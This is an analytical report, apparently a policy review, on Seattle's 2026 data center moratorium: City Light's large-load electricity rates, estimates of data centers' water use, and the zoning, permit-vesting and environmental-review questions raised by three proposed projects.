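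By April 2026 the proposal applied only to data centers. The Council adopted that version in July as part of the ordinance setting electric rates for 2027 and 2028, and it took effect immediately. The narrower version does not cover the university or the port, so if either adds a large new load, the extra cost of its power will go into the rates that ordinary customers share.

From the April slides and Seattle City Light's summary of the adopted policy, the process works like this:

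1. A data center asks for new or expanded service of 10 MVA or more.
2. It signs a power service agreement. The company pays upfront for the new infrastructure it needs and accepts responsibility for related costs for the life of the contract.
3. It waits in a queue until City Light has secured the power and finished the connection.
4. Once connected, it pays a rate based on the incremental cost of buying and delivering its power.
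5. It must invest in conservation and in demand response, which means cutting its use when the grid is under strain.

The queue addresses the physical shortage of power, and the payment rules address cost shifting. Together they offer stronger protection than a higher rate alone, because raising the rate would not supply the power City Light still lacks.

City Light gave no price for the new class in either document, and there may not be a single price, since the cost will depend on what the utility can buy for each project. The April slides list proposed 2027 rates for City Light's largest ordinary customers. They would pay 12.04 cents per kilowatt-hour at peak times and 6.02 cents off-peak, plus monthly charges that include $5.70 for each kilowatt of peak demand. One data center in this ordinary class pays about $984,000 a month. New data centers will pay more, but without a price or a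 formula, outsiders cannot tell whether the new rate would cover the full cost.

A threshold of 10 MVA is low compared with other utilities' rules. *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariffs and Rate Design Across the U.S.* (2026) reviewed large-load tariffs, the special price schedules that utilities write for big customers, as of November 2025. About 40 percent of approved tariffs and 79 percent of pending ones had thresholds above 20 MW. A low threshold suits a utility of City Light's size because even a 15 MW customer would account for more than 1 percent of its average demand.

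Tacoma Public Utilities' *Resolution No. U-11413* creates a rate class for customers requesting at least 10 average megawatts over any 12 consecutive months. An average megawatt is one megawatt delivered continuously, so Tacoma's threshold measures energy used over a year, while Seattle's measures the size of the connection. A data center with a 12 MVA connection that averages 7 MW would fall under Seattle's policy but not meet Tacoma's threshold. Tacoma's class also covers very large loads in general, as City Light's did in its earlier draft.

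City Light had considered a second test based on peak demand but dropped it. Managers reasoned that almost any existing customer would need a bigger connection to reach 10 MVA, and so would trigger the policy anyway. The exception would be a customer whose connection is already much larger than it needs. For example, an older data center with spare capacity could fill its racks with high-power AI chips without requesting new service.

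### The general rate increases

The July ordinance also raised rates for nearly everyone, by an average of 9.5 percent in 2027 and again in 2028, or almost 20 percent in total. City Light projects further increases of 7 to 11 percent a year through 2032, according to Axios' *Seattle-area electricity rates are set to soar* (2026).

Seattle City Light (2026) attributed its rising costs to aging infrastructure, inflation, tariffs, supply chain problems, higher wages and the need for new power and transmission. Most of these pressures would exist even if no more data centers were built in Seattle. These increases are not a charge for the five proposals, none of which City Light has connected.

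City Light's strategic plan lists data centers, along with electric vehicles and electric heating, among the sources of growth that are making power more expensive. Some of the general rate increase may therefore cover preparations for data centers the utility expects. A breakdown of the new spending by cause would show how much.

How much a particular bill rises can also have little to do with demand. In the April rate slides, the monthly bill for a house without electric heating rises from $97 in 2026 to $107 in 2027 and $116 in 2028. The bill for a small apartment without electric heating rises from $39 to $46 in the first year, about 16 percent. The apartment's increase is larger in percentage terms because City Light is raising the fixed monthly charge, which makes up more of a small bill.

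In 2027, rates will rise 9.5 percent for homes, 9.7 percent for the large general service class, and 9.1 percent for the high-demand class, which covers even bigger users and includes at least one existing data center. Larger customers therefore do not always get smaller increases. In May, a Review Panel member asked why high-demand customers were getting a below-average increase. Staff answered that these customers had changed when they use power, which made them slightly cheaper to serve. That explanation is plausible, and a cost-of-service study, which traces a utility's costs to the customers who cause them, could test it.

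### The analysis due on July 1

The work plan asked City Light for an analysis as well as policies, rates and legislation. The utility met the second part of that request early, when its rate bill reached the Council's committee on June 17. It is unclear whether City Light also sent a separate written analysis by July 1.

On June 17, a Review Panel member asked what City Light would be expected to do about data centers. Rob Santoff, the interim general manager, replied that the utility was currently focused on the load policy. According to Seattle City Light's *City Light Review Panel Meeting Minutes* (2026), a team from several departments, including City Light staff, was handling water, land use and the other issues in the moratorium. The utility may well have regarded the load policy as its answer to the Council.

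To check the calculations behind the policy, an outsider would need City Light's forecast of the cost of new power for each hour, in both normal and dry years, and the spare capacity at the substations likely to serve data centers. City Light could release this information without naming a developer, so nondisclosure agreements need not prevent it, though the utility might fairly withhold details that would weaken its bargaining position when buying power.

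The Review Panel could ask for these figures, and its members include a retired utilities economist. But the panel is not entirely independent of the industry. Its commercial customer representative manages the Seattle campus of Sabey, one of the three companies that news reports linked to the proposals, and two other members work for Amazon and Microsoft. At the April meeting, six people objected to the Sabey manager's seat. The arrangement is defensible for a panel that advises on rates, because the seats exist to represent customers and data centers are customers, but the panel would be a poor choice as the only check on a data center policy. Its draft schedule includes a workshop on cost of service and rate design in early 2027, which could make some of the figures public before the Council's planned vote in March.

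### Costs that could still reach other customers

A data center might close or shrink before City Light has finished paying for the power it bought to supply it. In the invented example, suppose the utility had signed a 15-year contract at $100 per megawatt-hour and the data center left after five years. If the utility could resell the power for only $70, it would lose $30 million a year for the remaining ten years. Other customers would then pay almost as much as if the data center had paid the average price all along. The utility would make money if market prices had risen above $100, but relying on that would put its customers at risk of higher bills.

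These leftover costs are called stranded costs. The New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy Technical Analysis Survey* (2026) recommends dedicated large-load tariffs as one way to deal with them. Such tariffs commonly cover contract length, termination terms and collateral. Collateral matters because a developer may sign through a subsidiary that owns little besides the building, and the utility could recover very little of what it is owed if that subsidiary went bankrupt.

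City Light's upfront charge should cover most of the risk on equipment. The power contracts are harder to protect. In its summary, City Light makes a data center responsible for costs "for the life of the contract" but gives no minimum term, exit fee or collateral requirement. The ordinance or the individual agreements may include them. The customer's obligation should last as long as the utility's. If City Light commits to buying power for 20 years and the data center signs for 10, other customers bear the risk for the second decade. A private utility's shareholders might absorb part of such a loss, but City Light has no shareholders, and its managers told the Review Panel that ratepayers must cover all of its costs.

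Incremental cost is open to dispute because City Light will be buying power for electric cars, heat pumps and data centers at the same time, and must decide which purchases to assign to which customers. Assigning a cheap solar contract to a data center and expensive winter supply to everyone else would shift costs to those other customers, even if the data center's rate was called incremental. A data center also runs through January nights, when solar panels produce nothing. In its resource plan, City Light estimated that a source able to run day and night would be worth two to four times the cost of the same capacity of solar, so a rate based on cheap daytime power would be too low.

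Dry years raise a similar problem. When power costs drain the Rate Stabilization Account, City Light adds a surcharge to customers' bills. It planned to apply future surcharges only to the energy part of the bill, which would make heavy users pay more. In one example from the slides, a 2 percent surcharge on a large data center would rise from $19,676 to $27,335 a month. But if a new data center's demand forces City Light to buy extra power during a drought, and the surcharge spreads that cost over all customers, households would still pay some of it. To prevent this, the service agreement would have to assign the cost of that power to the data center.

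Requiring data centers to cut their power use when supply is short could reduce the risk of shortages considerably. City Light's resource plan counts on only about 15 MW of demand response by 2035. A 50 MW data center that could cut its use by 40 percent would provide 20 MW, more than the plan's total. But it would have to sustain that cut for days, because the shortages that most concern City Light come during long cold snaps. The utility's summary doesn't specify how much a data center must cut, for how long, or what happens if it refuses.

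Data centers outside Seattle can also raise the city's electricity costs because they compete with utilities for new power projects. Post Alley's *Seattle City Light Faces a Looming Power Shortage* (2026) reports that Amazon recently outbid Puget Sound Energy, a neighboring private utility, for a 9,400-acre solar project in Oregon. A City Light official told the site that such competition drives up the price of new power. City Light can charge a data center in SoDo for the power it needs, but it has no way to charge one in Oregon for raising market prices. Seattle might therefore still pay more for new power even if a permanent ban sent developers elsewhere in the Northwest.

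## Water: cooling methods and utility measurements

Seattle Public Utilities had until October 30, 2026 to send the Council its analysis of data centers' water use, along with proposals to protect other customers' bills. The City of Seattle (2026) stated in the ordinance's findings that data centers "require significant water supplies for cooling equipment" and that their combined effects might extend to watersheds and wastewater treatment.

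Web and news searches in early December found no public copy of SPU's report. SPU may have sent it to the Council without posting it, or it may be late. The agendas in Seattle Channel's *2026-2027 Governance and Utilities Committee* (2026) include no data center item from SPU, but they run only to October 8, three weeks before the deadline. The committee took up a bill on SPU's general water rates twice in July, but the bill's title does not mention data centers.

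### How cooling uses water

Nearly all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, which a cooling system has to move outdoors. The system's design largely determines how much water this takes, according to Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* (2026), a white paper for environmental advocates and funders.

Evaporative cooling works the way sweating does. In a cooling tower, warm water from the building trickles down through moving air. Some of it evaporates, which cools the rest before it returns to the building. Removing one kilowatt-hour of heat this way evaporates about 1.5 liters of water. The minerals from the evaporated water stay behind, so operators regularly drain some of the remaining water and refill the tower to keep scale from clogging it.

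Air cooling doesn't evaporate water. In mild weather, fans can blow outside air past the servers. In hot weather, the building usually needs refrigeration, which works like a home air conditioner and uses much more electricity than fans alone.

In a closed loop, water or another coolant circulates through sealed pipes, picks up heat at the servers and returns after it has cooled. Bean (2026), in *Water and Datacenters*, a presentation to a New Mexico legislative committee, explains that "closed loop" is not a specific technology and does not guarantee low water use. Water use depends on how the coolant loses its heat. A site that cools it with a radiator and fans evaporates almost no water. But if the sealed pipes pass their heat to a second circuit that runs through a cooling tower, the tower evaporates water, even though the sealed loop never needs a refill.

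One data center in Tukwila appears to use dry cooling. Its operator, DataBank, told South Seattle Emerald that the facility had added no cooling water since opening in 2000 and used about 50,000 gallons a year for things like sinks and toilets. Even if all that water evaporated, it would remove only about 15 kilowatts of heat on average. The one hall the reporters toured held nearly 1,000 servers, which give off far more heat than that, so if the company's figure is right, the heat must be leaving through the air. Burkhard Englert, a computer scientist at Seattle University, found the claim consistent with a well-built closed loop but called the company's framing "legitimately informative but self-interested". He thought that suggesting the whole industry works this way would be an overstatement.

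Bean notes that every cooling technology involves a tradeoff between water and energy. Seattle's climate probably makes it easier to save water. Air cooling needs the most extra electricity on hot summer afternoons, but City Light's supply is tightest during cold snaps in dry winters, when outside air can do much of the cooling. SPU's reservoirs usually fall until October, so air cooling would also save water when SPU has the least to spare.

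Refrigeration equipment still adds to the electrical capacity a building needs, and power bought during a regional heat wave can be expensive. SPU and City Light would have to weigh these effects together, but the Council gave them deadlines four months apart.

### Which water counts

Withdrawal is all the water a site takes in. Consumption is the part that does not return to the sewer or a river, mostly because it has evaporated. If a cooling tower takes in four gallons, evaporates three and drains one, it has withdrawn four gallons and consumed three.

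News reports often confuse water withdrawal with water consumption. In June 2026, Amazon disclosed that its data centers worldwide had used 2.5 billion gallons of water in 2025. AI Nexus Daily's *Amazon’s data centers used 2.5 billion gallons of water last year* (2026), a repost of a story from The Verge, described the water as consumed, while Particle.news' *Amazon Discloses 2.5 Billion Gallons Used by Data Centers* described it as withdrawn. SPU needs both measures because its pipes have to carry all the water a site withdraws, but the sewer receives only the part that isn't consumed.

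Generating electricity uses water too. Many power plants evaporate water for cooling, and water also evaporates from the reservoirs behind dams. The Water Foundation puts US data centers' direct consumption at 17 to 19 billion gallons a year and cites an estimate that generating their electricity consumed 211 billion gallons in 2023.

The larger number is a poor measure of demand on SPU's supply. Seattle's drinking water comes from the Cedar and South Fork Tolt rivers. City Light generates some hydropower on both, but its big dams are on the Skagit and Pend Oreille rivers. It plans to meet much of its growth with wind and solar, which use very little water. Generating electricity bought from elsewhere could still use up water in another watershed. A full environmental account would include that water, but its use would not raise the cost of tap water in Seattle.

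### An estimate for the five projects

Engineers compare sites by water use effectiveness:

water use effectiveness (L/kWh) = liters of water used on site in a year ÷ kilowatt-hours used by the computing equipment in that year

A lower number is better. The denominator excludes electricity for fans, refrigeration and lights. Amazon reports 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour for its own data centers. KIRO 7's *Amazon says its data centers are 7x more water-efficient than industry average* (2026) reports the company's claim to be seven times more water-efficient than the industry average, which would put the average at about 0.84.

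Suppose that all five projects that developers brought to City Light ran at their combined maximum of 369 MW for a whole year, and that all the electricity went to computing:

1. 369,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours is about 3.2 billion kilowatt-hours.
2. At 0.84 liters each, that takes 2.7 billion liters, or about 717 million gallons.
3. Divided by 365 days, that is about 2 million gallons a day.

The result depends heavily on the cooling system:

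| Liters per kWh | Basis | Million gallons a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Amazon's figure for its own data centers | 0.3 |
| 0.40 | Limit in a Colorado bill that failed this year | 0.9 |
| 0.84 | Industry average implied by Amazon's claim | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | All heat removed by evaporation | 3.5 |

The first three rows probably overstate how much water the projects would use with each kind of cooling. Data centers seldom run at full power all year, and part of the 369 MW would power cooling equipment, which the measure leaves out. Two of the five developers have also withdrawn. If the remaining three projects total 160 to 260 MW, run at an average of 75 percent of full power and use five-sixths of their electricity for computing, they would use about 0.5 to 0.9 million gallons of water a day at the industry average. The 75 percent and five-sixths figures are illustrative.

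The estimate of 2 million gallons is based on an upper bound for electricity use but only the industry average for water used per kilowatt-hour. A data center that relied entirely on cooling towers could exceed that average. The last row of the table is close to the physical limit on evaporation and doesn't include the water an operator would drain from the towers.

### Supply in an average year and a dry summer

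At the industry average, the five projects would have used two million gallons of water a day. That would have added about 2 percent to the region's use, which the Saving Water Partnership's *2025 Annual Report* puts at 97.9 million gallons a day for customers of SPU and 18 other local utilities. The partnership aims to stay below 110 million gallons a day through 2028, and the projects would have used about a sixth of the remaining margin.

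The same report helps check a claim the Seattle Mayor's Office (2026) made in May, that a single data center can consume as much water as a city of 50,000 people. Water use by the partnership's 1.4 million customers works out to about 70 gallons each a day, including use by businesses. At that rate, a city of 50,000 would use 3.5 million gallons a day, well above the estimate of 2 million for all five Seattle projects. The claim may be true of some very large evaporative facilities elsewhere, but it overstates the estimated water use of these proposals.

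Seattle Public Utilities (SPU) expects its existing sources to meet demand until well after 2060. Its *Long-Range Water Demand Forecast* puts their firm yield, the amount they can reliably supply, at 172 million gallons a day, and projects that total demand, including water sold to other utilities, will reach 137 million by 2039.

Seattle's water supply is tighter in summer. The city gets less rain in July and August than Tucson, Arizona, and its reservoirs depend on spring rain and melting snow. By August 6, 2025, the reservoirs had fallen to about 84 percent of normal for the date after dry weather and unusually high consumption, according to Seattle Public Utilities' *Water Supply Update* (2025). The utility still expected to have enough water for people and fish that summer, but it was relying more than usual on rain arriving in October.

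In May 2026, staff told the Cascade Water Alliance (2026), which buys water from SPU for several suburbs, that the past winter's mountain snowpack was the third lowest on record. Precipitation had been fairly high, but much of it fell as rain. SPU had filled its reservoirs early to prepare. SPU's estimate of 172 million gallons has not changed since it updated its supply model in 2016, so the utility should check whether the figure would still hold if such winters became common.

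Data centers that cool by evaporating water would use the most water in these same dry months, when SPU may be asking households to conserve. If regional demand rose to an illustrative 180 million gallons on a hot day, the 3.5 million gallons in the table's last row would add about 2 percent.

### Peak days and other customers' bills

Water utilities have to size pipes and pumps for their busiest days, so a site's yearly water use may not show its main effect on the utility. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a paper on data centers and public water systems, describes a data center in Newton County, Georgia, that requested 6 million gallons a day of capacity, which could have used up the county's whole surplus.

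A site with a low yearly average can still have this problem. Amazon says it uses outside air for roughly 90 percent of its cooling and evaporation only some of the time, Particle.news reported. On a very hot day, such a site might evaporate water almost as fast as one that runs cooling towers all year. At 0.12 liters per kilowatt-hour, the five projects would use about 102 million gallons a year, but they would use that much in a month if they removed all their heat by evaporation. SPU therefore needs each developer's expected maximum daily use as well as the yearly average. Bean describes two California bills that call for both figures.

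Water costs would probably shift to other customers differently from electricity costs. City Light is short of cheap power, so almost any large new customer raises its average cost. SPU has spare supply and must maintain its dams, treatment plants and mains however much water it sells, so a data center that paid the ordinary price and needed no new pipes could slightly lower other customers' bills. Their bills could rise if SPU had to enlarge the mains serving one site and recovered the money from everyone. The Water Foundation warns that households can end up paying for such upgrades.

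Charging the developer upfront for new pipes would cover much of that risk, and higher summer prices could cover part of the rest. Seattle Public Utilities (SPU) already charges homes more in summer. Its *Residential Drinking Water Rates* lists a top summer price about twice the price for the rest of the year. Bean's list of options for local governments also includes making large users offset their demand. Bernalillo County, New Mexico, adopted a version that requires publicly funded projects to offset all the water they use on site.

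The Council needs to know what bills would have been without data centers to judge whether the centers have raised anyone's bill. Seattle Public Utilities' (SPU) *2025-2030 Strategic Business Plan Update Executive Summary* projected average yearly increases of 4.0 percent for water and 5.5 percent for wastewater, including 6.3 percent for water in 2027. SPU made these projections before the five proposals became public, so its analysis should show what data centers would add to those increases.

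The work plan also asks SPU to consider cooling with non-potable water, such as treated wastewater or collected rain. WateReuse (2026), an association that promotes water recycling, lists a more reliable supply in dry places as one advantage of recycled water. In Seattle, rain is scarce in the months when cooling needs the most water. Treated wastewater is available all year, but it needs its own pipe. It also often contains more minerals than drinking water, so operators have to drain their cooling towers more frequently. If a data center keeps drinking water as a backup, SPU still has to reserve capacity in case the other source fails.

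### Wastewater

Cooling towers would send much less water to the sewers than they take in. If the five projects evaporated 3.5 million gallons on a hot day and drained one gallon for every three evaporated, they would discharge about 1.2 million gallons. King County's West Point plant, which treats much of Seattle's sewage, can handle 440 million gallons a day. The plant is most strained during storms, mainly in the wetter months, when cooling towers use less water. A local sewer pipe could still be too small to carry the discharge from a large site.

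The quality of the discharge may matter more than the volume. If a data center drains one gallon for every three that evaporate, the drained water would have about four times the mineral concentration of the original supply. It would also contain chemicals that operators add to prevent corrosion and bacteria. The Water Foundation warns that discharges can harm waterways through heat and contaminants. The danger is greatest where a site discharges directly into a stream. In Seattle, the water would normally go through a treatment plant first, but conventional treatment removes little dissolved salt.

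SPU runs the city's sewers and the county runs the treatment plants, so SPU would need the county's help to estimate these effects, but the work plan does not name the county's wastewater agency. Utilities commonly base sewer charges on how much water a customer takes in, so a data center that evaporates most of its water might ask for a discount. SPU could check the claim with a separate meter on the water the site drains.

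### What local meters could measure

National averages combine sites with different climates and cooling systems. The Water Foundation found that two-thirds of data center construction since 2022 has been in areas of high water stress, where conditions may be very different from Seattle's. National forecasts of data center water use also disagree. WateReuse's slides give 17 billion gallons for 2023 and a 170 percent increase by 2030, which would bring the total to about 46 billion. The Water Foundation's range for 2030 is 60 to 110 billion.

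SPU's billing records could provide better evidence, but the city first has to identify its data centers. When Councilmember Rinck asked on May 11 how many there were, Council staff could not give a definite answer, South Seattle Emerald reported. City Light could match the addresses of known data centers with SPU's water accounts. Sites that use more water in August than in January probably evaporate it for cooling. Daily readings, where the meters record them, would show each site's peak use.

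A downtown data center may share a water meter with offices or restaurants, and only a separate meter on the cooling system would isolate the water used for cooling. City Light's meters measure all the electricity a site uses, so dividing water use by that total would make the site look more efficient than it would under the standard measure.

Tukwila has the largest cluster to study. Seventeen of the 18 data centers in its industrial park report a combined maximum of 80 to 113 MW. But Tukwila belongs to Cascade, which receives its water from SPU under a bulk contract averaging 33.3 million gallons a day, according to the Cascade Water Alliance (2025). SPU's customer records may therefore not show how much water each building uses, and SPU would need Tukwila's cooperation to find out. Sundberg reported that state lawmakers are discussing mandatory reporting of data centers' water use, which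 could eventually make this easier.

Existing sites are small, and many may be older than the AI systems that a new 50 or 100 MW center would house. Some newer chips can run with warmer coolant, which makes it easier to remove heat without evaporating water, but a denser building has more heat to remove from the same space. Meters at existing sites can measure how much water is used for cooling in Seattle's weather. For a new design, SPU would also need the developer's engineering estimates and a meter on the finished building to check them.

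## Land use: permit records and zoning analysis

The Seattle Department of Construction and Inspections (SDCI) has until January 2027 to propose zoning and building rules for data centers. The City of Seattle asked in its work plan for standards that "avoid, minimize, or mitigate" the effects on neighboring land uses and utilities. A news search in early December 2026 found no coverage of a draft law, briefing or public notice from SDCI. The department may have posted documents that reporters did not cover, and its deadline was still weeks away.

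SDCI's permit files already contain useful evidence. Since April, developers have filed plans for at least three data centers in the city, including two large projects that can go ahead despite the moratorium.

### Spacing between data centers

A spacing rule sets a minimum distance between data centers. Digital Realty wants to build a data center at 301 Virginia Street downtown. It already runs one in the Westin Building, a few blocks away, according to KIRO 7's *Data center planned for downtown Seattle in spite of looming moratorium* (2026). If SDCI set the minimum distance at half a mile, the rule would prevent the new building.

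Requiring half a mile between data centers would limit the noise, heat and blank walls in any one neighborhood. But customers of a co-location facility often want direct connections to networks and companies in nearby buildings, so the distance could make a new facility less useful to them.

Distance is also a poor guide to whether two data centers draw from the same substation, since two that are a mile apart may share one and two on the same street may not. If SDCI is mainly worried about overloaded equipment, it could limit the total data center load on each substation, though it would need City Light's figures.

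Other governments have chosen to concentrate data centers. Prince William County (2026), in Virginia, has a Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District, where the zoning code allows some data center uses by right, so officials must approve any plan that meets the written standards. Other uses need a special permit, which the county's elected board can refuse or approve with conditions. On June 9, the day Seattle passed its moratorium, the board ordered staff to revise which uses belong in each group, aiming to vote in September.

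SDCI could combine the two approaches by allowing data centers only in certain zones and requiring a minimum distance between them. If it wants to keep them out of residential areas, the industrial land in SODO is an obvious choice. But a spacing rule would limit how many could fit in the area where they are least likely to bother residents.

### Design and green building standards

Seattle has reviewed the design of a downtown data center before. In 2015 Clise Properties, which also owns the 301 Virginia site, proposed an 11-story building at Sixth Avenue and Bell Street, much of it windowless space for computers. Seattle DJC's *Here's what Clise data center at Sixth & Bell might look like* (2015) reported that the company had cut the plan to nine stories and added a 40-foot base with shops and offices. The architects said the changes better suited the scale of Bell Street. The floor area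 fell from 165,000 square feet to about 133,000.

Standards like these can keep a data center from making a street lifeless, but they do much less to limit its electricity use, because an operator can put more powerful computers on fewer floors.

A green building standard could require a data center to share its waste heat. Pipes carry heat from the data centers in the Westin Building across the street to help warm Amazon's offices, GeekWire reported. This reduces the energy needed to heat the offices, but not the electricity the computers use. Sharing heat also depends on having neighbors who need it, so a rule requiring heat recovery could work well downtown but accomplish little near warehouses.

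Noise limits would apply more widely. In 2024 Fairfax County, Virginia, proposed tighter rules on noise, building design and location for every data center in the county (Schneider and DeLorenzo, 2024, *Fairfax County, Virginia, Proposes Updated Zoning Regulations Related to Data Centers*). The county's elected board asked for the changes on March 19 and scheduled its own hearing for July 16, less than four months later. By comparison, SDCI's schedule of about seven months to write its proposal is reasonable, although Seattle is writing its first set of rules and Fairfax was updating existing ones.

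### Different rules for different sizes and types

The Council told SDCI to distinguish large data centers from "small, medium, or co-located/mixed use" ones. These categories overlap, because a co-location facility can also be large.

SDCI could regulate Digital Realty's project strictly for its size or more leniently for its type. The permits describe a co-location data center in a building with other uses, and the company calls it "a highly connected, network-dense facility, not an AI data center". But the project is big enough that the moratorium would have blocked it, according to *Seattle’s Historic Moratorium Didn’t Stop This Data Center* (Krieg, 2026).

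Lin, the moratorium's lead sponsor, has favored some protection for co-location. In the City Council's June 9 announcement, he included cancer research among the services that rely on the city's smaller co-location sites and contrasted these sites with "mega AI data centers". But rules based on a data center's type are hard to enforce, because a co-location landlord could rent three floors to hospitals this year and to an AI company the next without changing the building. City Light can measure a building's power use, but an inspector would have to ask what the tenants' computers are doing. Size is therefore the better basis for the main rules, and any allowance for hospitals or emergency services could be a narrow exception.

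A size limit also has a weakness, since developers can design projects to stay just below it. One developer has already proposed a data center that would operate below the 20 MVA threshold at the Starbucks Center, the coffee company's headquarters in SODO, Connect CRE reported. Developers can apply to build any number of new data centers of that size during the moratorium. In the ordinance's findings, the Council expressed concern about the "combined and cumulative impacts" of data centers. A threshold for individual buildings cannot address those impacts without some limit on the total.

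### Consistency with state and federal law

SDCI has to write its rules while the state is still writing its own. Governor Ferguson wants the 2027 legislature to adopt the most comprehensive data center regulations in the country. Sundberg reported that a coalition of environmental and economic justice groups is asking for a three-year halt to all new data center construction in Washington, but the governor has not supported one. The halt would cover even the small facilities that SDCI might otherwise allow.

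State and city definitions could also conflict. This year's state bill measured a data center's size differently from Seattle's ordinance, so if both methods became permanent, a building could count as a large data center under one law but not the other. SDCI could avoid this by adopting the state's method once lawmakers settle on one.

The work plan does not name any federal laws. Federal air pollution law is likely to be relevant because data centers usually have backup diesel generators.

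SDCI's proposal must also comply with Washington's State Environmental Policy Act (SEPA). The Council exempted the moratorium from SEPA review as an emergency, but it would have trouble justifying the same exemption for permanent rules that a department spent seven months preparing. The city must decide whether a zoning change is likely to have significant environmental effects and, if so, study them in an environmental impact statement.

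Under the process in force last spring, opponents could appeal that decision to the city's hearing examiner before the Council voted. Staff told a Council committee on May 20 that opponents had filed about 25 such appeals against city legislation in ten years. The most common outcome was dismissal, which took one to four months. When the examiner upheld the city's decision, the appeal took 285 days on average. The examiner reversed a decision or sent it back in only two appeals.

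An appeal of that average length, filed in January 2027, would last into the fall, well past the end of the moratorium in June. At the same meeting, the committee discussed Council Bill 121215, which would abolish these appeals for zoning laws, so opponents would have to go to a state board or the courts. Its supporters were thinking of housing, but the bill would also make the data center schedule more realistic.

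### What developers have filed

Permit records are better evidence of developers' plans than the inquiries City Light received in the spring, because they give an address and a building. They are still only proposals. The table shows the three plans:

| Site | Proposal | Floor area |
|---|---|---|
| 301 Virginia St., downtown | Six stories: a data center on four floors, plus lab, office and retail space | 58,000 sq ft |
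| 3625 First Ave. S., SODO | Three buildings of four stories, later enlarged | 266,000 to 320,000 sq ft at first |
| Starbucks Center, SODO | Conversion of parts of two existing buildings | 45,600 sq ft |

Digital Realty filed for its proposed data center at 301 Virginia on May 29. The company would demolish a former Bed Bath & Beyond store that now houses Cannonball Arts, an art and music venue. Seattle DJC reported in *Proposed 301 Virginia data center gains more detail, with public meeting ahead* (2026) that the venue has a short lease. Demolition and construction should begin in 2027, according to Oladimeji's *Digital Realty Plans New Data Center in Seattle, Washington* (2026).

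The First Avenue South plan appeared a month earlier. The engineering firm PacLand filed it for clients it did not name, with a nominal value of $220 million, according to *$220M data-center plan emerges in Duwamish area* (Miller, 2026), published on April 29. The investment firm Carlyle Group had bought the 4.6-acre property five years earlier for $22 million. By June 22 the plan had doubled in size, according to *Duwamish area data center plan doubles in size* (Seattle DJC, 2026).

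This is probably the nine-story SODO project that Krieg said in October could proceed alongside 301 Virginia. The location and larger size match, but no report explicitly connects the two.

Krieg cited a Seattle Times estimate that 301 Virginia and the nine-story project would together add nearly 100 MW at peak. That is about 5 percent of the city's winter peak and half of what City Light assumes it can buy when the whole region is short of power. Some of this demand may be in addition to the 369 MW that developers discussed with City Light in the spring, since news reports did not name Digital Realty among the companies involved.

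Floor area is a poor guide to these loads. If 301 Virginia exceeds 20 MVA, it needs at least 325 watts per square foot of the whole building. That leaves at most about 80 MW for the SODO project. If the SODO project is the enlarged First Avenue South plan, it would need about 150 watts per square foot or less. A zoning rule based on square footage could therefore regulate 301 Virginia less strictly, even though it would use more power per square foot.

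The Starbucks Center plan is the least certain of the three. Baxtel's *20MW Data Center Proposed for Starbucks’ Seattle HQ in Washington* reported that the building's owners called it a feasibility study and said they had no tenant. The developer, Colossus Data Center Advisors, was earlier involved in a Kansas project that was canceled. For the Seattle conversion, Colossus would put power and cooling equipment outdoors and remove about 29 parking spaces, so a standard that covered only new buildings would miss much of what the neighbors might see and hear.

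### Why two large projects can proceed

Washington's vesting rules give developers unusually strong protection. Under state law, a city must judge a complete building permit application by the zoning rules in force on the day the developer filed it. Seattle's code gives similar protection to many land use permit applications. These protections are meant to let people plan a project without worrying that the rules will change halfway through.

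The dates were close in Digital Realty's case:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| April 30 | Councilmembers announce that they will introduce a moratorium |
| May 19 | Sponsors introduce the bill |
| May 29 | Digital Realty files for 301 Virginia |
| June 9 | The Council passes the moratorium |
| June 11 | The mayor signs it, and it takes effect |

The company filed 11 days before the vote and 13 days before the moratorium took effect. Read literally, the ordinance could still have stopped the project, because it prohibits "processing, or approval" as well as new filings and makes no exception for pending applications. But a city ordinance cannot take away rights that state law protects. In June, GeekWire wrote that permitting officials, and possibly the courts, would likely decide the project's fate. By October, Krieg was reporting that both large projects could move forward.

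Councils can adopt a moratorium without a prior hearing partly to keep developers from rushing in applications. Seattle left almost six weeks between the announcement and the vote. Miller had pointed out in April that developers could avoid a moratorium by filing early. There is no proof that either developer filed for that reason, and a six-story design takes more than a few weeks to prepare. Still, an earlier vote would probably have stopped at least 301 Virginia.

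Vesting will probably also exempt the two projects from most of the zoning rules SDCI is now drafting. For example, if the Council adopts a spacing requirement in March, it would not apply to 301 Virginia as proposed. The projects will probably still have to pay City Light's higher charges for new data centers, because vesting covers land use rules, not utility rates.

A developer who substantially changes a project may have to file a new application, which the moratorium would block. If the unnamed developer enlarged the SODO plan after June 11, SDCI would have to decide whether the larger version still counted as the original project.

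### What environmental review can still require

A vested project still needs permits, and SDCI can review it under SEPA. The department starts with a checklist of the project's likely effects. If it expects no significant harm, it issues a determination of nonsignificance, with or without conditions. Otherwise, it requires an environmental impact statement, which compares alternatives and ways to reduce the harm.

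SEPA also lets the city attach permit conditions that address specific harms identified in the review, such as requiring sound barriers around cooling equipment or limiting when an operator tests its generators. The city can refuse a permit if the harm is significant and reasonable conditions would not be enough. Either decision must be based on environmental policies the city has formally adopted, so SDCI could not use SEPA as a substitute for the moratorium.

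Many SEPA reviews end without an environmental impact statement. In July 2026 the Washington Department of Ecology decided that an expansion in East Wenatchee by Sabey, a data center company, did not need one. The department's *Modified Determination of Nonsignificance* (2026) covers Sabey's plan to enlarge a building that it had permission to build but had never built. The department also released a health impact assessment and a draft permit, and stated in *Sabey Data Center, East Wenatchee* (2026) that it planned to approve the application. 301 Virginia may raise different concerns because it is on a dense downtown block, but the Sabey case suggests that opponents cannot rely on SEPA to stop the project.

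On October 5, Seattle DJC's *Meeting on data center downtown* (2026) reported that SDCI had scheduled a remote public meeting on 301 Virginia for 5 p.m. on a day later that month. The department was taking comments as it considered whether to require more environmental review. The activist group 350 Seattle urged people to ask for a delay.

Krieg gave the date as "Tuesday Oct. 17", but October 17 was a Saturday. The article appeared on Tuesday, October 20, a few hours before 5 p.m., so the session was most likely that day. News searches found no report of what happened there or of a later decision by SDCI.

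Requiring a full environmental impact statement would add months and might produce the best public evidence so far on a large data center in Seattle. SDCI could ask about the building's effects on a particular substation, its noise at the nearest apartments and its need for cooling water. The other departments have to estimate such effects for data centers in general.

### The exemption for existing data centers

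The moratorium allows any facility that was operating on June 11, whether above or below the 20 MVA threshold, to apply for up to 20 MVA of additional capacity. A data center that opens later does not qualify, so a developer could not open a 19 MVA center this winter and then use the exemption to double it.

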